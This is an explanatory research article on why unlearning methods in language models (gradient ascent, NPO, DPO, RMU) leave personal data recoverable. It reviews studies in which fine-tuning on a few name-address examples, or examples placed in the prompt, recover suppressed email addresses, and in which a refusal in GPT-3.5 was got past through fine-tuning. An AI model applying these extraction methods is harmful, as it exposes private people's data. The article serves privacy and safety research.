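# Why LLM unlearning fails against fine-tuning attacks: suppressed outputs and information left inside the model

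## Unlearning, private data and the fine-tuning attack

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had not been in its training set. Developers of large language models want it mainly for personal details, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge collected from the web in their training data. Most unlearning methods train the model a little further, and a small amount of different training afterwards can often bring the data back.

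In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, on news articles and on Enron emails that a US regulator had made public. The model memorised personal details from the emails, such as which address belonged to which person. To make it unlearn them, the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which steers the model towards replies such as "sorry, I don't know". When they then asked for the details, the model gave none of them. After they trained it on 50 examples, it answered correctly about two times in three.

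An attacker does not need to already have the address they want to recover. *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of attack on personal data and found that fine-tuning on as few as 10 people's records could recover details about other people. The models in that study had lost the data through ordinary later training. *PrivUn* extended the test to models that had undergone deliberate unlearning.

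### How a model produces an address

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An email address may take five tokens, one for the username, one for the @ sign and three for the domain. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. The numbers that determine how each layer does this are the model's weights. The weights stay the same whatever the user types, while the hidden states exist only while the model is processing a particular text.

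After the last layer comes the output layer, which turns the final hidden state into one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A decoding rule then picks the next token; greedy decoding, for instance, always takes the most probable one. The probability of a whole address y, given a question x, is the product of the steps:

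P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

If a model gives each of an address's five tokens a probability of 0.9, it outputs the full address with a probability of 0.59. Lowering the first token's probability to 0.01 reduces this to less than 0.007, so the model almost never outputs the address, even though it predicts the other four tokens as well as before.

Training sets a model's weights. The trainer shows the model a text, measures how improbable the model made the actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable, called the gradient. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure later on a smaller set of examples. Google Cloud, which sells fine-tuning, distinguishes full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, from parameter-efficient tuning, which updates a small subset and costs much less.

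### What models memorise, and what they guess

Language models can memorise personal data from their training text without anyone planting it there on purpose. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, estimated that the Pile, a public training set of 383 billion tokens, contains about 12.6 million email addresses and 280,000 US phone numbers. They checked 483 personal details by hand and prompted the Pythia models, which EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, with up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded each detail in its original document. With greedy decoding, the 6.9-billion-parameter model completed 13.6 per cent of the details exactly, and the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, completed 2.7 per cent. The larger model completed about 20 per cent of the email addresses but only about 3 per cent of the phone numbers.

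Part of that gap may have little to do with memory. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested multilingual models in 32 languages and measured how much of each email address or phone number the prompt already contained. The prompt and the email address overlapped by 90 per cent on average when their largest model completed the address correctly, and by 50 per cent when it failed. When they kept only prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to nearly zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed prompts that already contained most of the digits, such as a fax number that differed by one digit.

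These models reproduced few details to begin with (about 1 per cent of the email addresses), so the result does not invalidate the Pythia figures. But it does show that a correct email address is weak evidence of memorisation on its own, because anyone who knows a person's name, employer and the employer's usual address format can write a plausible address without having seen it.

Unlearning is easier to test on private data, such as phone numbers, than on general knowledge. A phone number has one correct value, and apart from the area code it can't be inferred from other facts about its owner. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Canadian social insurance numbers, which can't be worked out from another person's number or from a birthday. In contrast, a model that has lost the sentence "Paris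 is the capital of France" can infer the fact from train timetables, histories and novels, and can state it correctly in many ways. With private data, a researcher can check whether the string is right, and if the string is arbitrary, a correct answer is hard to explain unless the model already held it or has just been taught it.

Earlier work found that storing an unlearned model's weights at lower precision could restore forgotten knowledge. Hu and colleagues tried this on private data and recovered little, so findings about general knowledge do not automatically carry over to private data.

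However, private records can depend on the same weights even when the facts in them are unrelated. In *PrivUn*, Chen and colleagues unlearned some of the Enron records and measured how much the others faded. How much a record faded was unrelated to its owner's place in the network of who wrote to whom. Under gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, it correlated strongly (0.73) with how closely the record's gradient matched those of the targeted records. This overlap in weights may be one reason why training on some people's records revives other people's.

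### The standard of true forgetting

An unlearning task divides the data into a forget set, which holds what the model should lose, and a retain set, on which the model should keep its performance. A model's utility is how well it still performs on everything it was not meant to forget. The original model is the model before unlearning. The ideal result is the retrained model, which has learned from everything except the forget set. Residual information is whatever an unlearned model holds about the forget set beyond what a retrained model would hold.

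Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, put the task as a minimisation. Write p* for the probabilities that the retrained model assigns to its possible outputs, and p_u for those of the unlearned model. The developer then looks for

p_u = arg min D(p, p*), over all p that the method can reach,

where D is some measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The formula compares outputs and nothing else. Two models can agree on every output and differ in their weights, so a method could meet this definition perfectly and still leave residual information behind.

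Retraining the model without the private data would solve the problem, but it costs far too much for a single request. Removing one person's address from the Pile leaves almost all of its 383 billion tokens to train on again, so the second training run costs about as much as the first, and the next request would require a third. The developer would also need to find every copy of the data, which is hard in text collected from the whole web.

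Researchers therefore build their retrained models on a small scale. In *PrivUn* the retrained model is the released Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned only on the news articles. After three passes over 50 examples (the DPO model had ten), it produced about 13 per cent of the Enron details, although the experimenters had never trained it on the Enron forget set. Guessable address formats probably account for some of this. Some may also come from Meta's original training data, since the Enron emails have been public for about two decades. An unlearned model's score after an attack should therefore be compared with a retrained model's score after the same attack, rather than with zero, and the gap between the two is the evidence of residual information.

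### Who can run the attack

In a fine-tuning attack, an attacker trains an unlearned model further to bring back forgotten data. The attacker needs to be able to train the model, some examples to train it on, and a way to query it afterwards, but doesn't need the original model. Someone with only chat access cannot run this attack, but can try other attacks, such as putting examples into the prompt.

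Attackers who can download a model's weights are in the strongest position. They can train the model as they like, read its token probabilities and hidden states, and try again as often as they want, and the developer cannot recall the file. Developers commonly release weights this way. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the US company Thinking Machines put the full weights of its first model, Inkling, on the public repository Hugging Face when it released the model in July 2026. Attackers don't need a data centre either. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, which runs fine-tuning jobs for customers, is open to everybody and offers models as large as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking.

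Customers of a fine-tuning service for a closed model can upload examples and use the modified model, but the company keeps the weights. In 2023 this access was enough to extract email addresses. The Oman Observer's *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (2024), a reprint from The New York Times, describes how Rui Zhu, a doctoral candidate at Indiana University who worked on the Janus attack, emailed a reporter whose address he had obtained from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model refused such requests in ordinary chat, but after fine-tuning on a short list of the newspaper's staff and their addresses, it supplied more. Of these, 80 per cent of the work addresses were correct, while many of the personal ones were slightly or wholly wrong. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse but had not applied unlearning, and work addresses at one company are the easiest kind to guess. The case therefore shows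 what fine-tuning access allows more clearly than it shows what the model had memorised. The Janus researchers put the cost of an attack through such a service at under 20 dollars.

According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Google still offers fine-tuning, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how to do it with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

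The attacker's other requirement, a few genuine records, may also not be strictly necessary. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples the models had generated themselves, and recovery of real name and email pairs still rose. But the gain was much smaller when the values were random strings, or when the researchers had first applied negative preference optimisation (NPO), a more controlled relative of gradient ascent. An attacker with real records is therefore, for now, the more serious threat to a properly unlearned model.

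### Outputs, hidden states and weights

Output-level forgetting means the model no longer produces the data when asked. Representation-level forgetting means the data can't be read from the hidden states either. Neither means the data has been erased from the weights, and a toy model small enough to work through by hand shows why.

The model stores one digit for each person, 7 for Alice and 4 for Bob. To answer a question about someone, it multiplies the stored digit by a gate to get the hidden state, then multiplies the hidden state by an output weight to get the answer. The gate and the output weight both equal 1, so the answer for Alice is 7 × 1 × 1 = 7. The stored digits, the gate and the output weight are all model weights, and unlearning sets one of them to 0. An answer of 0 means "no digit". An attacker who knows only Bob's digit then adjusts the gate and the output weight until the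 model answers 4 for Bob.

| What unlearning sets to 0 | Alice's stored digit | Hidden state for Alice | Answer for Alice | Answer for Alice after training on Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The output weight | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| The gate | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Alice's stored digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the output weight to 0 removes the answer, but anyone who can inspect the hidden state can still find the 7. Setting the gate to 0 also empties the hidden state, but the 7 remains in the weights. Both are shallow forgetting, in which the outputs are clean but residual information remains deeper in the model. Training on Bob's record undoes both changes, because the model can answer 4 for Bob only if the gate times the output weight equals 1, and it then outputs Alice's digit too. This training does not undo a change to the stored digit itself.

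An output filter is an even clearer example of suppression, because it blocks text without changing the model's weights. According to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that a filter that blocked every verbatim copy of the training data still let the information through when users asked for it in a slightly altered style.

A real model has no labelled slot for Alice's digit. Training spreads what the model learns over a great many weights, which also serve other purposes, and no known inspection can certify that an address is gone from all of them. Researchers have to infer whether it is gone from what they can measure. If an attack recovers an arbitrary number that nobody has retaught the model, some information about it must have remained, but a failed attack may only have been too weak. Li and colleagues caution that a model that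 stops giving an answer has not necessarily kept the whole record intact, since fragments or general tendencies may be enough to rebuild it.

What an unlearning method is meant to do does not reliably predict whether it removes the data from the model. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods meant to remove knowledge, such as gradient ascent and NPO, from those meant only to suppress it, such as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles hidden states. Yet of these methods, RMU resisted fine-tuning best in *PrivUn*, though it greatly reduced the model's utility.

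## What gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and RMU do to a model

Gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and RMU are all kinds of fine-tuning. They differ in their loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. Anything that doesn't affect the loss may change or stay as it was. Hu and colleagues fit most such methods into one form, which comes to

L = L_forget + λ × L_retain

The first term makes the model forget, the second preserves its utility, and λ sets the balance between them. In the formulas below, P(y | x) is the probability that the model being unlearned assigns to the answer y given the question x, and P₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model assigned to it. E_F and E_R are averages over the forget set and the retain set.

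### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training minimises −log P(y | x), which is small when the model finds the right answer likely. Gradient ascent (GA) reverses the sign:

L_GA = E_F[ log P(y | x) ]

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so making the private answer less probable still lowers the loss, however improbable the answer already is.

GA is meant to undo the effect of training on the data, which raised P(y | x), by training in the opposite direction. But the model also learned from many other texts before, during and after it learned the address, and GA reverses the direction of training only from the model's current weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), concludes that GA starts a new training path instead of retracing the original one, and that this leaves the model's internal representations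 largely intact.

The effect on a single token follows from the softmax. Write z_v for the score of token v, p_v for its probability, and y for the private token. Then

log p_y = z_y − log Σ_u exp(z_u)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The derivative of this with respect to the private token's own score is 1 − p_y. With respect to any other token's score it is −p_v. Training subtracts the gradient, so one step of size η produces these changes:

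change in z_y = −η(1 − p_y)

change in z_v = +η p_v, for every other token v

The private token's score falls at every step, and faster as the token becomes less likely. Every other token's score rises in proportion to its probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that penalties in reinforcement learning have the same effect on the alternatives. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, because the probability concentrates on a few tokens.

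Suppose the model is about to produce the first token of someone's email address, and only three tokens are possible. The private token has a probability of 0.90, and the others have 0.07 and 0.03. The table shows the effect of GA with a step size of 2, adjusting the scores directly instead of through the weights.

| Step | Private token | Second token | Third token | Change in the private token's score |
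|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.030 | |
| 1 | 0.868 | 0.095 | 0.038 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.811 | 0.140 | 0.049 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 0.699 | 0.232 | 0.068 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.461 | 0.444 | 0.094 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 0.116 | 0.800 | 0.084 | −1.08 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.971 | 0.024 | −1.77 |
| 7 | 0.0001 | 0.996 | 0.004 | −1.99 |
| 8 | 0.000002 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | −2.00 |

With greedy decoding, the model stops producing the private token at step 5. GA continues past that point, and from step 7 the private token's score drops by about 2 per step for as long as training continues. The third token's score never falls, but its probability peaks at step 4 and then shrinks because the second token's score rises much faster. The model ends up almost certain of a wrong token only because that token was originally the second most likely.

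We would not expect a retrained model to be so certain, or to give the correct token a much lower probability than every alternative. That low probability is useful to an auditor, and Hu and colleagues recover private data by looking for the least probable tokens.

GA lowers a private token's score at a rate proportional to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives that token, so the score falls most slowly where the model is most confident. If the model gives the first token of an address a probability of 0.9 and the last token 0.999, the first token's score initially falls a hundred times faster. GA can therefore stop the model from producing an address by suppressing one token, while the others remain easy to predict.

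GA also doesn't determine where in the model the change happens. The scores are z = Wh, where h is the final hidden state and W is the output layer's weight matrix, so changing either W or h can lower z_y. In practice, the gradient passes back through every layer, so the earlier layers usually change a little. But the loss would be just as low if only W had changed and h still held the whole address.

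### NPO

Left to run, GA damages the rest of the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, called this catastrophic collapse: the model's utility quickly drops to zero and its answers turn into gibberish. They designed NPO to slow it down. Let r be the ratio of the answer's new probability to its original one, r = P(y | x) / P₀(y | x). The loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) × E_F[ log(1 + r^β) ]

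where β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Unlike the GA loss, this one can't fall below zero. Its gradient for one example follows from the chain rule:

∇L_NPO = (2/β) × β r^(β−1) ∇r / (1 + r^β)

The original model is fixed, so ∇r / r equals ∇log P(y | x), which is the GA gradient. Substituting it gives

∇L_NPO = [ 2r^β / (1 + r^β) ] × ∇log P(y | x)

For each example, NPO pushes the model in the same direction as GA, and only the strength differs. The weight in square brackets is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. β strongly affects how soon it shrinks.

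| r | Weight with β = 0.1 | Weight with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.00002 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.18 | 0.0000000002 |

Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 in *PrivUn*. At that setting, NPO hardly reduces the gradient relative to GA until the answer is already very improbable. In the worked example, the private token's probability falls to 0.005 at step 6, where NPO's gradient would still be about three quarters the size of GA's.

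The ratio r covers the whole answer, so it is the product of the ratios for each token. If each of an address's five tokens becomes a hundred times less likely, r is 10⁻¹⁰ and the weight is 0.18. If the first token becomes ten billion times less likely and the other four don't change, r and the weight are the same. In the second case, the push on the other four tokens weakens along with the push on the first, although the model predicts those four as well as before.

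Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO diverges "exponentially slower" than GA in a very simple setting. They used logistic regression, a model with a single layer and two possible answers, and assumed that the examples to be forgotten were nearly unrelated to one another. After t training steps, the distance the model has moved is proportional to t under GA and to the logarithm of t under NPO.

A rough argument shows where the logarithm comes from. Let s = −log r, so that s grows as the answer is suppressed. Once r is small, the weight is about 2r^β, or 2e^(−βs), and each step increases s in proportion to this weight. The steps therefore shrink as s grows, and s grows roughly as (1/β) log t. With β = 0.1, training ten times as long adds about 23 to s, which makes the answer another ten billion times less likely. Under GA, training ten times as long multiplies s by ten. NPO also has no natural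 stopping point, but it drifts far more slowly than GA.

The evidence for actual language models is experimental. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They scored forgetting by the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. A value above 0.05 means the test could not tell the two apart. When the model had to forget 1 per cent of the authors, GA did best at its sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. At 10 per cent, NPO with a retain term was the only method that stayed above 0.05 and largely kept the model's utility. The test uses only outputs, so it could not have detected an author's details in the hidden states.

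Chen and colleagues compared the hidden states at each layer of the NPO model with those at the same layer of the original. The similarity score, where 1 means the representations are the same, stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 of 28.

### DPO

DPO was the starting point for NPO. Rafailov and colleagues had developed it to train chat models on pairs of replies, one of which people preferred to the other. For unlearning, the preferred reply is a refusal such as "I don't know", and the rejected reply is the private answer. Write r′ for the refusal's new probability divided by its original one, and r for the same ratio for the private answer, as before. The loss is

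L_DPO = −(1/β) × E_F[ log σ(βm) ], with m = log r′ − log r

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and m is the margin by which the refusal has gained on the private answer. If y′ is the refusal, the gradient for one example is

∇L_DPO = −σ(−βm) × [ ∇log P(y′ | x) − ∇log P(y | x) ]

Each DPO step raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the private answer, and the gradient weight σ(−βm) falls from one half towards zero as the margin m grows. The loss depends on these probabilities only through m, so any combination of changes that gives the same margin gives the same loss.

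The five-token address from earlier has a total probability of 0.59. If the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.0001, DPO could raise that to 0.9, a factor of 9,000, and cut the address's first token from 0.9 to 0.06, a factor of 15. The refusal's probability relative to the address's would then have risen by a factor of 9,000 × 15 = 135,000. The full address would still have a probability of about 4 per cent, so an attacker who asked for many random samples would soon see it. A second model could reach the same ratio by leaving the refusal at 0.0001 and making the address 135,000 times less likely, at about 4 in a million. Both models would have the same DPO loss and the same weight on the next step.

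Training probably favours something like the first model. The refusal is the same for every question, so one general change can make it more likely on all the forget examples at once, whereas making each address less likely takes a separate change. The results in *PrivUn* fit this explanation. After Chen and colleagues applied DPO to a fifth of the Enron records, the model's score on questions about the news articles, which it was supposed to remember, fell from 27.4 to 10.0. With half of the records, the score fell to zero. Yet the model unlearned on a fifth of the records scored 54.2 on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, slightly above the original model's 52.6. It seems to have picked up a habit of refusing while keeping most of its knowledge.

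### RMU

The losses of GA, NPO and DPO all depend on the model's output probabilities. RMU uses hidden states instead. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who wanted to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. Their first draft, which called the method CUT, pushed hidden states in a direction that stood for a novice's understanding of the topic. RMU replaced this with a random direction. As Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give it, the loss is

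L_RMU = E_F[ ‖h(x) − c·u‖² ] + α × E_R[ ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² ]

In this formula, h(x) is the hidden state at one chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the original model's hidden state at the same layer. The vector u is a random unit vector that the developer draws once before training and keeps fixed. The number c sets the length of the target vector, α is the weight of the retain term, and double bars denote a vector's length.

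On text from the forget set, the gradient with respect to the hidden state is 2(h − c·u). It points along the line between the hidden state h and the target c·u, and shrinks to zero as h approaches the target. GA and NPO have no such fixed target. RMU's loss doesn't include the probability of the private answer. The model stops giving that answer because its later layers can't produce anything useful from the altered hidden state. Dang and colleagues found that the highest score the model gave to any token was typically lower after RMU, which fits the wrong or nonsensical replies such models produce.

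If RMU met its target exactly, every token of every forget-set text would have the same hidden state at the chosen layer, so later layers would have no information to distinguish Alice's record from Bob's. In the toy model, this corresponds to setting the gate to 0, which leaves the stored digit in place. Real training doesn't fully reach the target, so the hidden states still differ somewhat. Later measurements test whether these differences still carry the data.

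The gradient reaches only the chosen layer and those before it, and developers usually train just a few of these. Li, Pan and colleagues found that updating the chosen layer and the two before it was enough. In the main experiment by Dang and colleagues, on the 32-layer model Zephyr-7B, the chosen layer was layer 7, c was 6.5 and α was 1,200. Training changed weights in layers 5 to 7 and left the other 29 layers unchanged. This reduced the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7 to 28.8 per cent, where guessing gives 25, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1 to 56.8.

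The choices of layer and c depend on each other. With c at 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed from layer 11 onwards. Hidden states are longer in later layers, and training barely moved those that were already longer than c. Dang and colleagues corrected this with Adaptive RMU, which sets the target's length in proportion to that of the original hidden state.

Studies of personal data have used the name RMU for different interventions. *REVS* (2024) applied it to email addresses and social security numbers in two models. It used layers 5 to 7 throughout, but the best value of c ranged from 0.16 to 1,000 depending on the model and the type of data. *PrivUn* computed the loss at layer 20 of 28 and lists layers 20 to 27 as the ones it updated, but a loss computed at layer 20 has no gradient in the layers above it. If that description is exact, *PrivUn* retrained only layer 20, and its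 RMU results may not carry over to the more common version with three early layers.

### Targeted and untargeted methods

DPO and plain fine-tuning on "I don't know" replies are targeted methods, because the developer specifies what the model should answer instead. GA, NPO and RMU are untargeted, because they move the model away from its old behaviour without specifying what should replace it.

Results from untargeted methods vary considerably. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained using NPO with a retain term gave fluent but incorrect answers about the TOFU authors it had forgotten, in much the same style as before. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested NPO on the WMDP biology questions and got strings of repeated characters. Their NPO model also revealed the forgotten knowledge when questioned in Spanish. They attribute these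 failures to not specifying how the model should reply or what the unlearning should cover, and propose training the model on refusals that explain why a question is off limits.

A well-explained refusal is better for users than gibberish, but it is further from the standard of true forgetting. A model retrained without a person's address will usually guess something plausible when asked for it. NPO's fluent wrong answers on TOFU come closest to this behavior.

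### Retain terms

RMU's loss includes a retain term, which keeps the model's hidden states on retain-set text close to those of the original model. GA, NPO and DPO don't include one, so developers usually add one of two retain terms.

One is ordinary training on the retain set:

L_RT = −E_R[ log P(y | x) ]

The retain loss is the GA loss with its sign reversed, computed on the retain set instead of the forget set. It raises the score of each correct next token by η(1 − p_y) and lowers the scores of all other tokens. Combining it with GA gives gradient difference.

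The other penalises any departure from the original model's predictions on the retain set:

L_KL = E_R[ Σ_v P(v | x) × log( P(v | x) / P₀(v | x) ) ]

The sum over all tokens v is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical, so it has no effect at the start of unlearning, when the two models are the same. Its effect grows as they drift apart. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct token, whatever probability the original model gave it, whereas the KL term preserves all of the original model's probabilities, including its mistakes.

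A retain term that is too strong can cancel the unlearning. In *PrivUn*, the original model gave 14.5 per cent of the Enron details when asked directly. After GA on a fifth of the records, with ordinary retain training, it gave 0.2 per cent of the details in those records. With the KL term instead, both GA and NPO left the figure at 12.2 per cent. Both KL models also scored exactly the same as the original on the news questions, so they had apparently hardly changed. Chen and colleagues chose their settings to preserve utility, which favours a model that has barely changed. KL divergence itself isn't the cause, because Hu and colleagues combined GA with a KL term and their model stopped giving postcodes altogether.

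A moderate retain term can also improve forgetting. Zhang and colleagues combined NPO with ordinary training on retain data and varied the weight of that training from 0 to 5. Utility rose as the weight increased, but the unlearned model's match with the retrained model improved only up to a weight of about 2 and then worsened. They suggest that the retain data preserves the general form of an answer, so NPO can act on the specific facts.

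The choice of retain data also affects what the model forgets. Li, Pan and colleagues used general Wikipedia text, because retain data close to the forgotten topic tended to teach the model that topic again. But the Wikipedia text did little to protect harmless knowledge of virology and computer security, and the draft version of their method removed much of it.

### What each loss constrains

| Loss | What it constrains | What it leaves free | When the push fades |
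|---|---|---|---|
| GA | The probability of the private answer | The hidden states, and what the model answers instead | Never |
| NPO | The probability of the private answer, relative to the original model | The same as GA, and most of the answer's tokens once one of them is improbable enough | Slowly, as the answer becomes less likely |
| DPO | The refusal's gain over the private answer | How likely the private answer remains, and the hidden states | As the refusal's lead grows |
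| RMU | The hidden states at one layer, on forget and retain text | The probability of the private answer, what the model answers instead, and the weights outside the trained layers | When the hidden states reach the target |
| Ordinary retain training | The probability of the correct next token in retain text | The hidden states, and all behaviour on forget text | As the correct token becomes certain |
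| KL retain term | All output probabilities on retain text | The hidden states, and all behaviour on forget text | When the outputs match the original model's |

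## Attack experiments on personal data

*PrivUn* tested attacks on nine unlearning methods, including GA, NPO, DPO and RMU. It ran most of them both with and without a retain term, for a total of 19 versions.

### The models and the tests

The original model was Llama-3.2-3B, trained for five epochs (passes over the data) on the Enron records and the news articles. The researchers divided the Enron records into a known set, which they gave to the unlearning method, and an unknown set, which they held back. In the main experiment, the known set was a fifth of the records. The published percentages increase in steps consistent with about 4,100 records in total, 820 of them in the known set.

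Four of the five other methods train the model on substitute answers. Random labelling uses invented answers, random mapping pairs each question with somebody else's answer, and a third method uses "I don't know". Who's Harry Potter derives its substitutes from the model's own probabilities after reducing the forget set's influence on them. The fifth method, Task Vector, trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original model's weights.

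The researchers tried to extract the details by asking for them directly, by asking with example questions and answers in the prompt, and by fine-tuning the model on 50 examples before asking.

| Model | Asked directly (%) | With examples in the prompt (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Epochs of fine-tuning | Score on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.53 | 29.94 | 60.60 | 3 | 27.35 |
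| Retrained | 0.02 | 4.95 | 13.14 | 3 | 26.69 |
| GA | 0.49 | 0.49 | 54.27 | 10 | 26.71 |
| NPO | 0.49 | 0.24 | 56.83 | 3 | 23.78 |
| DPO | 0.00 | 30.61 | 65.98 | 10 | 9.97 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 18.32 | 10 | 8.35 |

Each percentage is the share of records the model answered correctly. The percentages cover the known set for the four unlearned models and the whole forget set for the original and retrained models.

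### What came back

All four methods in the table almost stopped the model from answering direct questions. Training on substitute answers worked much less well. Random mapping raised the share of correct answers to 30.73 per cent, about twice the original model's, and to 40.73 per cent with ordinary retain training. This is probably because random mapping trains the model to give real email addresses in answer to hundreds of questions about people. Except that the addresses belong to the wrong people, this closely resembles a fine-tuning attack.

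When the prompt contained examples, the plain DPO model gave 30.61 per cent of the details, about as many as the original model. The DPO version with a KL retain term gave none when asked directly and 51.10 per cent with examples. Examples also raised the plain DPO model's score on the news questions from 9.97 to 24.76. The refusals were apparently tied to bare questions, and a prompt in another format did not trigger them. But when plain DPO was used to unlearn half of the records, examples in the prompt recovered nothing, while fine-tuning still recovered 67.92 per cent.

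Putting examples in the prompt recovered less than 0.5 per cent of the details from the models unlearned with GA and NPO. The same test recovered 4.95 per cent from the retrained model, presumably because it guessed them. GA and NPO had therefore suppressed even some addresses that a model could guess without training on them.

Fine-tuning on 50 examples recovered more than half of the known set from the GA, NPO and DPO models and had almost the same effect on the unknown set. GA had reduced direct answers about the unknown records to 0.43 per cent without training on them, and the attack raised the figure to 54.68 per cent. Unlearning reduced direct answers about both sets to below 1 per cent even when the known set was only 5 per cent of the records.

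This pattern suggests that GA had disabled a general ability to answer such questions with an address, and that a few examples were enough to restore it. Removing 820 addresses separately would not have stopped the model from giving about 3,300 others. Setting the gate to 0 in the toy model has the same effect as disabling this general ability.

With a KL retain term, GA and NPO barely changed the model, so the fine-tuning attack had little to undo. Recovery after the attack was 66.10 per cent for GA and 64.58 per cent for NPO.

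RMU had the lowest recovery, but its score on the news questions fell from 27.35 to 8.35. With examples in the prompt, the RMU model still scored only 9.51, compared with 36.38 for the original model. RMU's MMLU score fell only from 52.59 to 50.45, but MMLU just requires choosing between given answers. A model that has trouble producing any specific answer will also produce few addresses, so the low recovery may reflect damage to the model as well as forgetting.

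### Fine-tuning also works without unlearning

The original model had not unlearned anything, yet the same kind of attack raised its score from 14.53 to 60.60 per cent. It evidently contained many addresses that it did not output when prompted. An attack on an unlearned model both reverses some of the unlearning and makes the model better at answering this kind of question.

In *The Janus Interface*, Chen and colleagues had already found a large effect of this kind. They trained GPT-2 models on the Enron emails, then on Wikipedia text until the models had largely stopped giving the email addresses in them. When prompted with the owner's name, the largest model, GPT-2-XL, gave 0.11 per cent of 10,097 addresses. After fine-tuning on 30 pairs of names and addresses that were excluded from the test, it gave 35.19 per cent.

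Direct questioning often extracts little personal data. Luo and colleagues, for example, supplied the owner's name and got the correct email address from a 13-billion-parameter model on 0.06 per cent of their prompts. The Janus result shows that such a low rate is not enough to conclude that a model retains little personal data.

For the smaller GPT-2-large, a single pair raised recovery to 15.47 per cent, ten pairs to 30.61 per cent and 30 pairs to 32.10 per cent. One person's email address contains almost no information about thousands of other people, but it teaches the model what kind of answer to produce and which domain to use. When all the attack examples ended in yahoo.com, so did nearly 90 per cent of the addresses the model produced.

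Most of the recovered addresses could have been guesses, because many Enron employees had addresses made from their names and enron.com. Among 3,283 addresses at other domains, fine-tuning raised the share recovered from GPT-2-XL only from 0.19 to 3.71 per cent. If the attack performed equally well on addresses at other domains in both tests, it recovered about half of the enron.com addresses.

The social security numbers in the same study are better evidence of memorisation. GPT-2-XL gave about one of the 1,618 numbers (0.06 per cent) before the attack and about 34 (2.08 per cent) after it. Nobody can guess a nine-digit number from a username that often, so the attack recovered some information the model had kept, but at a far lower rate than the Enron headline figure suggests.

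The tests on commercial services are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 699 of 1,000 Enron addresses after fine-tuning on ten examples. Llama-2-7B gave none after 100 examples, although 98 per cent of its replies contained an email address. Chen and colleagues suggest that Meta had left the Enron emails out of its training data. That would explain why the model had not memorised the addresses, but after 100 examples it should still have guessed a few enron.com addresses correctly. Its total failure may mean that the fine-tuning worked badly, which makes Llama-2 a poor control for GPT-3.5.

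A better control compares models that differ only in whether they trained on the addresses. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) used a similar control but varied the addresses instead of the models, comparing Enron addresses in the training corpus with an equal number that were not in it. When the prompt did not reveal the domain, the models did better on the addresses from the corpus, so they had memorised some of them. Given only a name, however, they predicted few addresses correctly, and most of those followed a standard pattern.

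To compare two models under attack, Li and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on examples that a GPT-2 Medium model had generated, and attached it to both. One model had learned 100 target addresses and partly lost them through later training on Wikipedia text. The other had the same training without the targets. The adapter raised the first model's score from 42 to 63 per cent and left the second's at 13 per cent. Since the change in weights was identical, the extra 21 points depended on the first model's earlier training. The adapter may also have suited the first model better, because the researchers had trained it on that model.

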